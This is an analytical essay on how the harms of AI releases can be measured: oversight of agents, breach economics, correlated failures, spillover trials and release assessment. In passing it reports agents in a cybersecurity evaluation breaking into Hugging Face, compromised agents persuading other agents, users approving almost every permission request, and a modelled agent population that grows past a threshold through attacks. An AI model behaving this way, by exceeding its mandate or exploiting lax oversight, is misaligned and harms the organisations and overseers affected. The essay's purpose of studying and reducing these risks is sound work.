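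Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed, so the fall in approvals overstates any fall in oversight.

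User approval may have been a weak check anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, though they rejected 39 percent of its plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

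Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects. The decline also shows people getting used to routine requests within a session rather than relaxing because a model has improved. Testing for risk compensation would require giving some users a better model, keeping similar users on the old one, and comparing how many errors each group lets through.

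The effect of weaker checking depends on how good the checking was before. Suppose an update halves an agent's errors. If users caught 17 percent of errors before the update and catch 5 percent after it, harm still falls by about 43 percent, because most errors were already getting through. If careful users caught 90 percent before and catch 70 percent after, the share of errors that gets through triples, and harm rises by half.

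### When a better model exposes a company to more damage

A company gets more out of a capable model by giving it access to more data and systems, but then a break-in can do more damage. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security:

> profit = (capability + readiness) × deployment − deployment²/2 − expected breach loss − security spending
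>
> expected breach loss = [deployment / (deployment + security spending)] × (severity × deployment × capability)

Readiness measures how well the firm is organised to use AI, and the squared term is the rising cost of reorganising work around AI. In the second line, the square brackets give the chance of a breach and the round brackets give the damage.

Choi sets severity from the average cost of a data breach in each industry, at 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare. The formulas then give these results when the model's capability rises from 0.5 to 2:

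| Firm and model | Deployment | Security spending | Expected breach loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, old model | 2.15 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.30 |
| Retail, new model | 2.62 | 0.50 | 3.12 | 3.42 |
| Healthcare, old model | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Healthcare, new model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The retailer upgrades even though its expected breach loss quadruples, because the new model is worth more than the extra loss. The choice is rational, and nobody has misjudged the risk.

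The healthcare firm would deploy the new model a third less widely, spend more on security, and still expect to lose more from breaches. It would do better to keep the old model. Choi's main result is that a firm can respond to better AI by using less of it when breaches are severe enough. A developer that assumed firms would use each better model more widely would be wrong about firms like this one.

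The result assumes that a more capable model comes with more access. A firm can instead give each agent only the data and permissions its task requires. If the healthcare firm does this completely, it has no reason to cut back. However, Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The industry figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of how much AI these firms use.

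Breaches also harm customers and business partners, and the firm ignores those losses when it chooses. Choi calculates how much deployment a regulator would allow if it counted those losses but could control only deployment. With Choi's assumed figures for harm to outsiders, the retailer's deployment would fall from 2.62 to 2.26 and the healthcare firm's from 1 to zero.

As Choi acknowledges, the attacker in the model is passive and each firm decides in isolation, so this is a partial-equilibrium analysis. Attackers might put more effort into attacking a firm whose AI can reach more of its systems. Competition might also push the healthcare firm into an upgrade it would otherwise refuse, raising its expected breach loss from 1.5 to 2.

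### One fault in many companies at once

If many firms choose the same model, they can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that costs the firm $100,000. If the firms use unrelated models, about ten of them have the fault in a typical year. If they all use one model and the fault is in that model, none of them has the fault in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year they all do and lose a total of $100 million. The average yearly loss is $1,000 per firm in both cases.

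Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, measure the difference with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes. For the worst 5 percent of years, the shared fault gives:

> $100,000 × 0.01 / 0.05 = $20,000 per firm

With unrelated models, the figure is below $2,000 and approaches $1,000 as the number of firms grows. Adding firms that use the shared model doesn't reduce the $20,000.

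A safer model can increase the risk to the whole group. Suppose the shared model halves the chance of a fault to 0.5 percent. Each firm that switches cuts its expected loss from $1,000 to $500, and a test of any one agent would correctly show that it is safer. Once all the firms have switched, however, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years is $10,000 per firm, more than five times what it was with unrelated models.

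Attackers have another reason to prefer a shared model. Finding a fault may take the same work however many firms use the model, but the reward grows with each additional firm.

Using different models helps less if the agents respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can fail together, even without a model in common, if they follow each other more closely under stress. For example, trading agents might all start copying each other's sales when a market falls. A compromised agent can also persuade others to take harmful actions without exploiting any technical flaw in them.

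Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, conclude that only prevention, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model, can remove the risk of a shared, irreversible failure. Monitoring cannot remove that risk, but it works much better for harm that someone can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible, though a single fault could trigger many of those at once. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and describe estimating real ones as the main open problem.

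### How safety work can make a developer bolder

A developer can compensate for lower risk as well, by building or releasing a more capable system. In a simple model, a company gets a value of *C* + *k* from a system with capability *C* if it is safe, and zero if it causes a catastrophe. Here *k* is the value of carrying on without the system. The company takes the amount of safety work, *S*, as given and chooses *C*:

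> chance of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−*C*/*S*)

A small increase in capability raises the company's reward by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a proportion 1/*S*. The company stops where these are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if *S* is less than *k*. With *k* = 1, and a technical limit of 3 on capability, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
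|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it gives the company a reason to build a system it would otherwise not have built. Once capability reaches its limit, more safety work reduces the risk. Aeroplanes followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, few people would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. After flying became common, further improvements made it much safer, because pilots had little to gain from using those improvements to fly recklessly.

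The results in the early rows depend on how the company values the outcomes. If it considered life without the system as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of avoiding catastrophe would stay at 37 percent until capability reached its limit. If it considered life without the system worse than a catastrophe, safety work would help from the start. The company also has to judge the risk correctly. If *S* is 2 but the company believes it is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the true chance of avoiding catastrophe is 22 percent instead of 61 percent.

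This kind of compensation happens only if a developer is holding back. A developer that already builds and releases the most capable system it can has no restraint to relax, so safety work reduces risk without this offset. Anthropic was holding back before it released Fable 5, whose safeguards allowed a wider release but also blocked the use that had worried the company. Safety work is less likely to encourage extra risk if it protects systems that a developer would have released anyway. Competition can make the problem worse, as in the race models above, because a little more capability may be enough to win.

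### Safety work that would have happened anyway

Safety work funded by outsiders can also replace work a developer would have funded itself. Suppose a charity pays for ten safety studies, and a developer would have paid for seven of them a few months later to make its products more reliable. The charity has added three studies, brought seven forward, and saved the developer some money. On this argument, charities should favour work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as research on how to verify compliance with an international treaty.

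In a more controversial version of the argument, safety work that prevents a small, visible failure might also prevent the response that this warning would have prompted, leaving long-run safety about where it would have been. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Proponents think the incident gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, and that further incidents could lead governments to act.

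The argument holds only if the incident is small enough to recover from, people draw the right lesson from it, and the resulting safeguards work against worse failures. Companies might instead fix whatever caused the embarrassment and leave the underlying problem alone. One break-in is also little evidence of how governments would respond to the next. Even the argument's proponents limit it to systems that could not take over, because a failure by a more powerful system might leave nobody able to respond.

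## How economists measure spillovers, and what can be applied to AI

Ordinary randomised trials are badly suited to measuring spillovers because they rest on the assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call this interference.

### A gain taken from the control group

Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 80 vacancies, and employers will fill all 80 whatever happens. A programme coaches 100 of the job seekers, chosen at random.

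| | Coached people who find jobs | Uncoached people who find jobs | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | – | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 |
| Half coached | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 80 |
| Everyone coached | 80 of 200 (40%) | – | 80 |

According to the trial, coaching raises the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But the number of people working hasn't changed, because ten coached people have taken jobs that would have gone to ten of the others. If a government coached everyone because of this result, employment would not rise.

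To separate the effects, let Y(d, s) be the average outcome for people whose own treatment is d (1 if treated, 0 if not) when a share s of all the people in the market is treated. Then:

> direct effect = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)
>
> spillover effect on the untreated = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)
>
> total effect on the treated = Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0)
>
> average effect on everyone = s × Y(1, s) + (1 − s) × Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

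With half the town coached, these are +20, −10, +10 and 0 percentage points. The trial measures only the direct effect.

Hidden car trackers are the opposite case. A trial would find about the same theft rate for cars with and without a tracker, even if the trackers had reduced theft for everybody.

To measure anything beyond the direct effect, a researcher needs Y(0, 0), the outcome when nobody is treated. Once the programme starts, the researcher can no longer observe that outcome in the town and has to find a substitute.

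### Job placement in France

One substitute is a set of places that the programme leaves out entirely. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013) studied a programme that helped young, educated job seekers in France find work. They held two lotteries across 235 local labour markets, such as cities. The first set the share of eligible job seekers in each market who would be assigned to the programme, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The second determined which job seekers they would be.

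The markets at 0 percent provide Y(0, 0). If unassigned job seekers in the 50 percent markets do worse than those in the 0 percent markets, the programme has probably harmed them. An ordinary trial also has unassigned job seekers, but it has no 0 percent markets to compare them with.

After eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains didn't last and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers outside the programme, especially in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. In those conditions, hiring one person is most likely to keep another from finding work. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit.

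This method assumes that effects stop at the edge of each market. If coached job seekers took jobs in a neighbouring town where no one was coached, people there would also do worse, and the estimated harm to the uncoached would be too small. The method also can't detect a change that reaches the whole country, such as employers everywhere becoming choosier. And it needs many separate markets, since even 235, divided evenly among the five shares, leaves only about 47 for each.

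### Cash transfers in Kenya

Spillovers often cross boundaries, and a researcher can then measure how much treatment there is nearby. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied GiveDirectly, a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. At their peak, the transfers amounted to over 15 percent of a year's local GDP in the villages that received them, enough to plausibly affect the whole local economy.

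The researchers divided 653 villages into 68 groups of neighbouring villages. A lottery assigned GiveDirectly to work in two thirds of the villages in some groups and one third in the others. In each chosen village, every household with a thatched roof was eligible, about a third of all households. The researchers then surveyed recipients, their neighbours and local businesses, and recorded the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month.

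Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the programme. Recipients' spending had risen by a similar amount, so simply comparing the two groups' gains could have suggested that the money had almost no effect. The non-recipients' extra income came mostly from wages, because local businesses were selling more. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to the local economy.

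Villages that got no money were not a clean control group, because a business's sales depended on how much money reached the surrounding villages as well as its own. The average household had seven other villages within 2 km. Egger and colleagues therefore measured the money arriving in rings around each village, out to 20 km, and used a statistical test to decide how many rings to count. For nearly every outcome, they counted only the first 2 km.

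This method uses villages with little transfer money nearby to estimate Y(0, 0). As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison would miss any effect that was the same in every village in the area, regardless of distance. The money also came from outside donors and was tiny relative to the Kenyan economy. A national programme paid for by taxes could have quite different effects, including on interest rates and the currency.

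### Tuition subsidies and a model solved twice

When a policy covers a whole country, a researcher can use a model to calculate the outcome that can't be observed. Heckman and colleagues did this for the $500 tuition subsidy. In their model, people with different abilities choose how much to study, train and save, and the pay for each skill depends on how many people have it. They fitted the model to data on the American economy and solved it first with wages held fixed. They then solved it again with wages allowed to change, finding the level at which the wages people expected when they made their choices matched the wages those choices produced.

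A single equation gives a rough idea of the second solution. Enrolment rose by 5.3 percent at fixed wages. Let E be the percentage rise once wages adjust, and suppose that each 1 percent rise lowers graduate pay enough to put off *b* percent:

> E = 5.3 − *b* × E, so E = 5.3 / (1 + *b*)

A *b* of about 10.5 gives their answer, a 0.46 percent rise in enrolment. If *b* were half as large, the rise would be 0.85 percent. Their model has no single number like this, but it has to represent the same reaction, so its result is only as reliable as the evidence on that reaction.

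The model also shows how hard it is to find anyone a national policy doesn't affect. With the $5,000 subsidy, 97 percent of people made the same choice about college as they would have without it. Yet before counting the higher taxes that paid for the subsidy, people who skipped college either way earned about $9,500 more over their lives, and people who attended either way earned about $7,700 less. The first group gained because fewer workers now had only a high-school education. Heckman and colleagues warn that neither group can serve as the comparison in a before-and-after study, because the policy changed their wages.

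### More and less exposed groups

A before-and-after study of this kind takes the change in an exposed group and subtracts the change in a less exposed one:

> estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group more exposed to a policy with the change in a less exposed group. It assumes that without the policy the two groups would have changed by the same amount, or in the same proportion, and that the policy did not affect the less exposed group.

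Mosk used this method to estimate a 120 percent rise in the Glasswing firms' disclosures. To check the first assumption, Mosk tested for an effect as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found none. Allowing for a separate long-run trend in the Glasswing firms' disclosures lowered the estimate to about 100 percent. The exposed group had only 13 firms, so one unusual firm could have accounted for the result, but leaving out any one firm gave estimates between about 100 and 140 percent.

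The second assumption is partly false, because independent researchers moved from the Glasswing firms' code to other companies' code. This raises the comparison group's disclosures and makes the estimated effect too small, but probably not by much. Before the launch, the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on Glasswing code together reported about 20 flaws a month in other non-Chinese code. Even if that number grew two and a half times, to about 50, the extra 30 would be about 1 percent of the more than 3,000 flaws published each month in that code. The researchers had reported almost no flaws in Chinese code.

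The Chinese firms' lack of a comparable model may not have lasted either. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws, describes GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mosk's data run to September 2026, so for the last month or two Mosk may have been comparing firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could download a similar model. On other benchmarks, the lag is closer to eight months.

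Measurements can also be wrong because evidence of attacks takes longer to appear for some products than for others. The first public evidence that attackers had exploited a flaw typically appeared on the day the flaw was published for Glasswing firms' products, but took a median of 175 days for Chinese products. Counting attacks only in the first three months would miss most of those on Chinese products, so for attacks Mosk also used a comparison group of 26 large firms from other countries, where evidence appears about as quickly as it does for the Glasswing firms.

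### What an uplift trial can estimate

A human uplift study is an ordinary randomised trial. If it takes place before release, hardly anyone else has the model, so it measures the direct effect when s is close to zero. This measurement is useful for estimating how much the model would help one novice with one task.

But the direct effect can change greatly as more people get the model. Suppose 100 bug hunters compete for $100,000 in rewards for finding flaws in a piece of software. The number of flaws is fixed, and only the first hunter to report a flaw gets paid for it. The model makes a hunter five times as fast, and each hunter's share of the rewards is proportional to their speed.

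| Who has the model | Income with it | Income without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $1,000 | – |
| One hunter | $4,808 | $962 | $3,846 |
| All but one | $1,008 | $202 | $806 |
| Everyone | $1,000 | – | – |

A trial before release would measure a gain of more than $3,800 per hunter, and a trial afterwards would measure about $800. But hunters gain nothing when everyone has the model. The software's owners and users gain, because its flaws are found up to five times sooner, but neither trial would include them.

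Crowding could matter in the same way for a criminal task if many fraudsters approach the same victims. It matters less where one person's success doesn't reduce another's chances, as when two people separately try to make a pathogen. In such cases, an uplift trial is a better guide to what each additional user could do, though not to how many additional users there would be.

### Varying defenders' access

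Staged access would allow something closer to the French experiment. A developer could sort hospitals into groups by region, draw a share for each group, and give that share of its hospitals an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws. These invented results show what the developer could learn:

| Share of hospitals with the tool | Breaches per 100 with it | Breaches per 100 without it | Breaches per 100 overall |
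|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| All | 8 | – | 8 |

In an ordinary trial that gives the tool to half the hospitals in every region, the tool would appear to halve breaches. But some attackers have moved to the hospitals without the tool, and giving it to every hospital reduces breaches by only 20 percent. If attackers instead gave up on hospitals because so many had become hard targets, breaches at the hospitals without the tool would fall below 10, and the trial would understate the benefit.

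The main obstacle is that attackers are not confined to regions. A ransomware group that gives up on hospitals in one region can attack hospitals in another, or switch to schools. The comparison groups with no access would then receive some of the displaced attacks, and the study would underestimate how much harm had moved. Sorting organisations by the software they run might work better than sorting them by region, because an attacker with an exploit for one product can't use it against another. But the groups would still overlap, because most large organisations run many of the same products.

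Withholding a defensive tool from hospitals for research would be hard to justify. But a developer that can't serve everyone at once has to choose an order, and GiveDirectly used a lottery to decide which Kenyan villages it paid first. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June 2026, it could have admitted the most critical applicants first and then chosen at random among those it considered equally urgent.

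### When everyone gets the model on the same day

After a general release of an AI system, no place is left without access to serve as a comparison. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) explains that its comparison of two groups of academics in different language settings can show that one group changed more than the other, but not how ChatGPT affected either group, because it became available to both.

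Suppose a release raises fraud by 30 percent in English-speaking countries, where the model works best, and by 20 percent elsewhere. The difference-in-differences estimate is 10 percentage points, which leaves out the 20 percent rise common to both groups. If fraud rose by 30 percent in English-speaking countries and 35 percent elsewhere, because banks in English-speaking countries responded faster, the estimate would be −5 points even though the release increased fraud in both groups.

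Some researchers do without a comparison group and look for a break in the trend. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether cybercrime jumped when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They fitted one line to the weekly data before that date and another to the data after it, which lets both the level and the slope change:

> reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × time since the release

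The first source was AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks, spam and other abuse. It had 464 million reports between January 2022 and October 2023. Weekly reports jumped by about 1.12 million at the release, roughly 24 percent above the earlier trend, but the slope of the trend did not change significantly. The second source, Chainabuse, had 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. Weekly reports there jumped by about 720, roughly three quarters above trend, and then rose faster than before. This result held after controlling for the price of Bitcoin.

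The data do show jumps, but the evidence that ChatGPT caused them is weak. Other changes around the same time could have produced the same pattern, such as a security company beginning to report addresses automatically. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in November 2022, which gave scammers a large group of worried customers to target. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams posted on Reddit, found a similar difficulty. Scams that try to start a conversation rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived but ready-made phishing kits were also spreading.

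The speed of the jump is another reason for doubt. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em dashes, which language models favour, in medical preprints (papers posted before peer review). It also tested for a break at ChatGPT's release and found no immediate jump. The share of preprints containing em dashes stayed around 4 percent for three quarters, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Criminals may adopt tools faster than medical researchers do, but it would be surprising if they had raised worldwide reports of malicious addresses by a quarter almost at once. Luu and Samuel could test this by fitting the same break at other dates. If equally large jumps appear in months without a model release, the one in November 2022 is weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

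Records of what criminals discuss are closer to the mechanism. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) analysed posts about fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found that mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards. AI terms appeared in only 0.17 percent of the material on fraud techniques. These counts are evidence of interest more than of harm, because criminals certainly discuss tools they don't use and may not mention some that they do.

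Raw counts have the same weakness on the defensive side. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The rise is too large and sudden to dismiss, but it combines the effect of Mythos Preview with that of every other model released in those months.

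Before-and-after reasoning can also make a release look harmless. Epoch AI notes that some people doubt Mythos Preview was a big advance, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and no cyber catastrophe followed. But defenders had already started fixing flaws, and OpenAI had restricted the riskiest uses. The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't show whether the model was harmless or whether precautions kept a dangerous model from causing one.

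### Filling the gap with simulation

If no comparison group shows what would have happened without the release, a researcher can use a simulation to estimate it, as Heckman and colleagues did in their work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts estimate how AI changes each factor and a simulation combines their estimates. Murray and colleagues used a very similar procedure for their nine models of cyberattacks.

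Researchers can use such a simulation to study a model before its release, and to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the model is released. But the results depend on the behaviour they assume. Economists can use decades of wage data to estimate how graduate pay responds to the number of graduates. Nobody has a comparable record of how attackers respond when their chance of success changes, or how quickly hospitals increase spending when attacks rise. If the experts assume that the number of attackers will double, every run will calculate the harm from twice as many attackers, so repeating the simulation cannot test that assumption.

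A researcher could check these assumptions against a past release. Given only what experts knew in March 2026, a simulation of Glasswing should have predicted a large rise in disclosures, little change in the number of exploited flaws, and independent researchers moving to other companies' code. A simulation that predicted only the rise in disclosures would have represented the model's abilities correctly but not how people responded.

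Small tests can be especially misleading when effects have a threshold. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that gain resources through successful attacks, use them to add agents, and lose agents to defences. If the agents don't collaborate, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they do collaborate, a larger population is more capable, so it grows by itself above a critical size.

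Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders shut down 20 percent of the agents each month, while each agent adds 0.001 new agents for every agent in the population. A population of *n* agents then gains 0.001 × *n*² agents a month and loses 0.2 × *n*. The gains and losses are equal at 200 agents.

| Agents | Added in a month | Lost in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 30 |
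| 250 | 62.5 | 50 |

A test with 20 agents would show the population quickly dying out, with no sign that 250 of the same agents would multiply. *Ecology of AI Agents* recommends increasing the deployed population gradually while testing how the agents' abilities grow with their number. Like the French experiment, this deliberately varies the scale of the treatment, but a tester who overshoots the threshold may not be able to go back.

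In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also borrow from ecology, deriving three indicators of risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. They propose using these indicators to assess particular applications of AI. Indicators of this kind describe a whole system, which an assessment of a single model in isolation does not. Ecologists can check a population model by counting the animals in a forest, but equivalent counts of attackers or malicious agents mostly don't exist.

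### A study of one release

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to give defenders access for six months and then release the model to everyone. It has 6,000 suitable applicants, mostly hospitals, utilities and local governments, but can't support them all at once.

The main outcome would be the share of organisations that suffer a confirmed break-in through a software flaw within six months. Counting published flaws would be easier, but it measures what defenders find rather than what attackers do. Public exploit code is also a poor measure of attacks. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with such code rose by about two thirds, while the number that attackers used did not change. Even measures of attacks can conflict. *SoK* cites two security companies, Mandiant, which reports that attackers now typically exploit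 flaws before a fix is out, and VulnCheck, which finds no change in the share exploited by the day of disclosure. The researchers should therefore choose the outcome and its source before the study starts.

They would sort the applicants into 120 groups of 50 that share as much software as possible, and draw a share for each group:

| Groups | Share with early access | Organisations with access | Organisations without access |
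|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 0 | 2,000 |
| 40 | Half | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | All | 2,000 | 0 |

Comparing the "all" groups with the "none" groups gives the total effect of early access. Comparing the organisations without access in the "half" groups with those in the "none" groups gives the spillover. These comparisons would miss any displacement that reaches all 120 groups equally, so the researchers should also track break-ins at similar organisations that never applied.

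Even this large study could detect only large effects. If 5 percent of organisations would otherwise have a break-in within six months, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to about 3.1 percent in the "all" groups, and the same chance of detecting a spillover of about 2.4 percentage points. Organisations in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, which makes the study less precise than these figures imply. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing would have been far too few. Running the study for longer would help, but after four to eight months an open-weight model might give every group, and every attacker, much the same abilities.

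For the general release, the researchers need a different comparison. They could rank organisations by how long they took to install patches in the year before the study, and test whether break-ins rise more among the slow ones after the release. They should measure this well in advance, as Mosk did with the independent researchers, because organisations picked for an unusually bad period tend to improve afterwards anyway. The result would show how much worse the release was for slow organisations than for fast ones. The researchers would still need a simulation to estimate its combined effect on both groups, and the six months of experimental data could make that simulation more realistic.

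None of this is possible with the data now available. Reports of AI-enabled crime rarely state which model the criminals used or how existing defences performed, as *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) points out. The developer would have to share:

- the date each organisation got access, and how much it used the model each week
- the dates of any leak, change in safeguards or earlier access for other customers
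- records of accounts it closed for cyber misuse, in a form that investigators can match with their own cases

A government would have to collect reports of break-ins from all 6,000 organisations, including small ones they would normally keep quiet. Each report would need the date, the flaw the attackers used, whether a patch existed, and any evidence of which AI model was involved. Organisations with early access may get better at noticing break-ins, which would make the model look less protective than it is. To correct for this, the government could have the same outside team inspect a random sample of organisations from every group.

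## Which kind of assessment should decide a release

Nobody has run such a study yet, and developers and governments have to decide on releases anyway. Some people think they should decide by assessing the whole ecosystem, meaning everyone who responds to a release. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. The harm from a model depends on the setting in which people use it.
2. Other people's responses are large enough to change the decision.
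3. An assessor can predict those responses well enough.
4. The assessor will predict them fairly.

### An email that is harmful only in its setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the premise about settings in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). A phishing email, in one of their examples, might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including ordinary marketing. Likewise, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are general questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

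They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails.

A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is fairly close to this, since they don't consider red-teaming or safety training useless. Tests of single models can also miss harms that people cause by combining models that are each safe alone.

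Engineers are used to assessing a product in its setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier AI mostly looks at abilities that aren't tied to any one application. A developer can't list every setting for a general-purpose model, and settings differ greatly. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) compares a multinational that has its own lawyers and audits with a small recruitment firm using an off-the-shelf tool. The EU's AI Act puts both in the same risk class, though the small firm is much less likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

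An assessor can also start from a harm and work backwards. For sexual images made without consent, the assessor would consider the websites that host them, the payment companies that serve those websites, and the charities that help victims get images removed. Any of these could reduce the harm without a change to the model.

The premise about settings is sound for most misuse. But an assessor can describe a setting in great detail and still assume that nobody in it will change their behaviour. The premise is a reason to study hospitals' old software, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should forecast what hospitals will do next.

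### When a response would change the decision

People's responses to a change have sometimes cancelled its whole direct effect, as when OxyContin was made harder to abuse and users switched to heroin. In other cases they have been too small to detect, as with the concern that people would drive more carelessly when wearing seat belts. Whether responses matter for a release also depends on how close the risk estimate that leaves them out is to the limit.

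Suppose a rule blocks any release that adds more than $20 million of harm a year. If the isolated estimate is $2 million, responses would have to make the harm more than ten times as large to change the decision. If the estimate is $18 million, a small increase in attacks would be enough. An assessor can therefore first work out how large a response would have to be to change the decision, and study responses closely only if one that large is plausible, which it won't be for many models.

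### How good a forecast has to be

Suppose responses to a typical release change yearly harm by about $20 million, as often up as down. An assessor who ignores them will typically be wrong by that amount. If forecasts of the responses are typically wrong by $30 million, an assessor who believes them will do worse. But the assessor can also give the forecast part of its weight:

> best weight = (typical response)² / [(typical response)² + (typical forecast error)²]

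Here that is 400 / (400 + 900), or 31 percent. If the forecast is that defenders will reduce harm by $26 million, the assessor should count on a reduction of about $8 million.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ignore responses | $20m |
| Believe the forecast | $30m |
| Give the forecast 31% weight | $17m |

Even a poor forecast has some value, so the premise about prediction can be partly true. But the formula assumes that forecast errors average zero and are unrelated to the size of the real response.

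Nobody knows how large the error in forecasts about AI releases typically is, because hardly anyone has checked one against what happened. Murray and colleagues found that predictions of added harm from human experts and from Claude sometimes differed more than tenfold. Some responses are easier to predict than others. Hospitals that have taken more than a year to install patches are unlikely to start installing them within a week, but any estimate of how many people will take up cybercrime because of a new model is close to guesswork.

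### Who makes the forecast

A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to underestimate every factor in the risk, and those errors don't average out. Suppose it uses the four-factor formula that Murray and colleagues applied to cyberattacks and sets each factor 15 percent too low. An outside reader might not object to any of the four numbers, but the total would be 48 percent too low, and $60 million of harm would be estimated as $31 million.

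Tests of the model alone have a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer gains little by building the most powerful hacking system it can around its own model, because if the system works, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for hacking. They want outsiders to lead red-teaming, but they also urge caution about the outsiders, since groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations produced much of the early evidence on AI and biological weapons.

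Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a safety claim depends on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. Forecasting how groups will respond to a release requires more such decisions, including which world to compare against and how quickly to assume each group reacts.

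A government could make the forecast instead, if it had the staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models. They warned that nobody at the European Commission's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it means for the office. They recommended a foresight unit and 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the safety unit as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

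Of the four premises, fair prediction has the least support at present. Outside review and published assumptions would strengthen it.

### The case for testing the model alone

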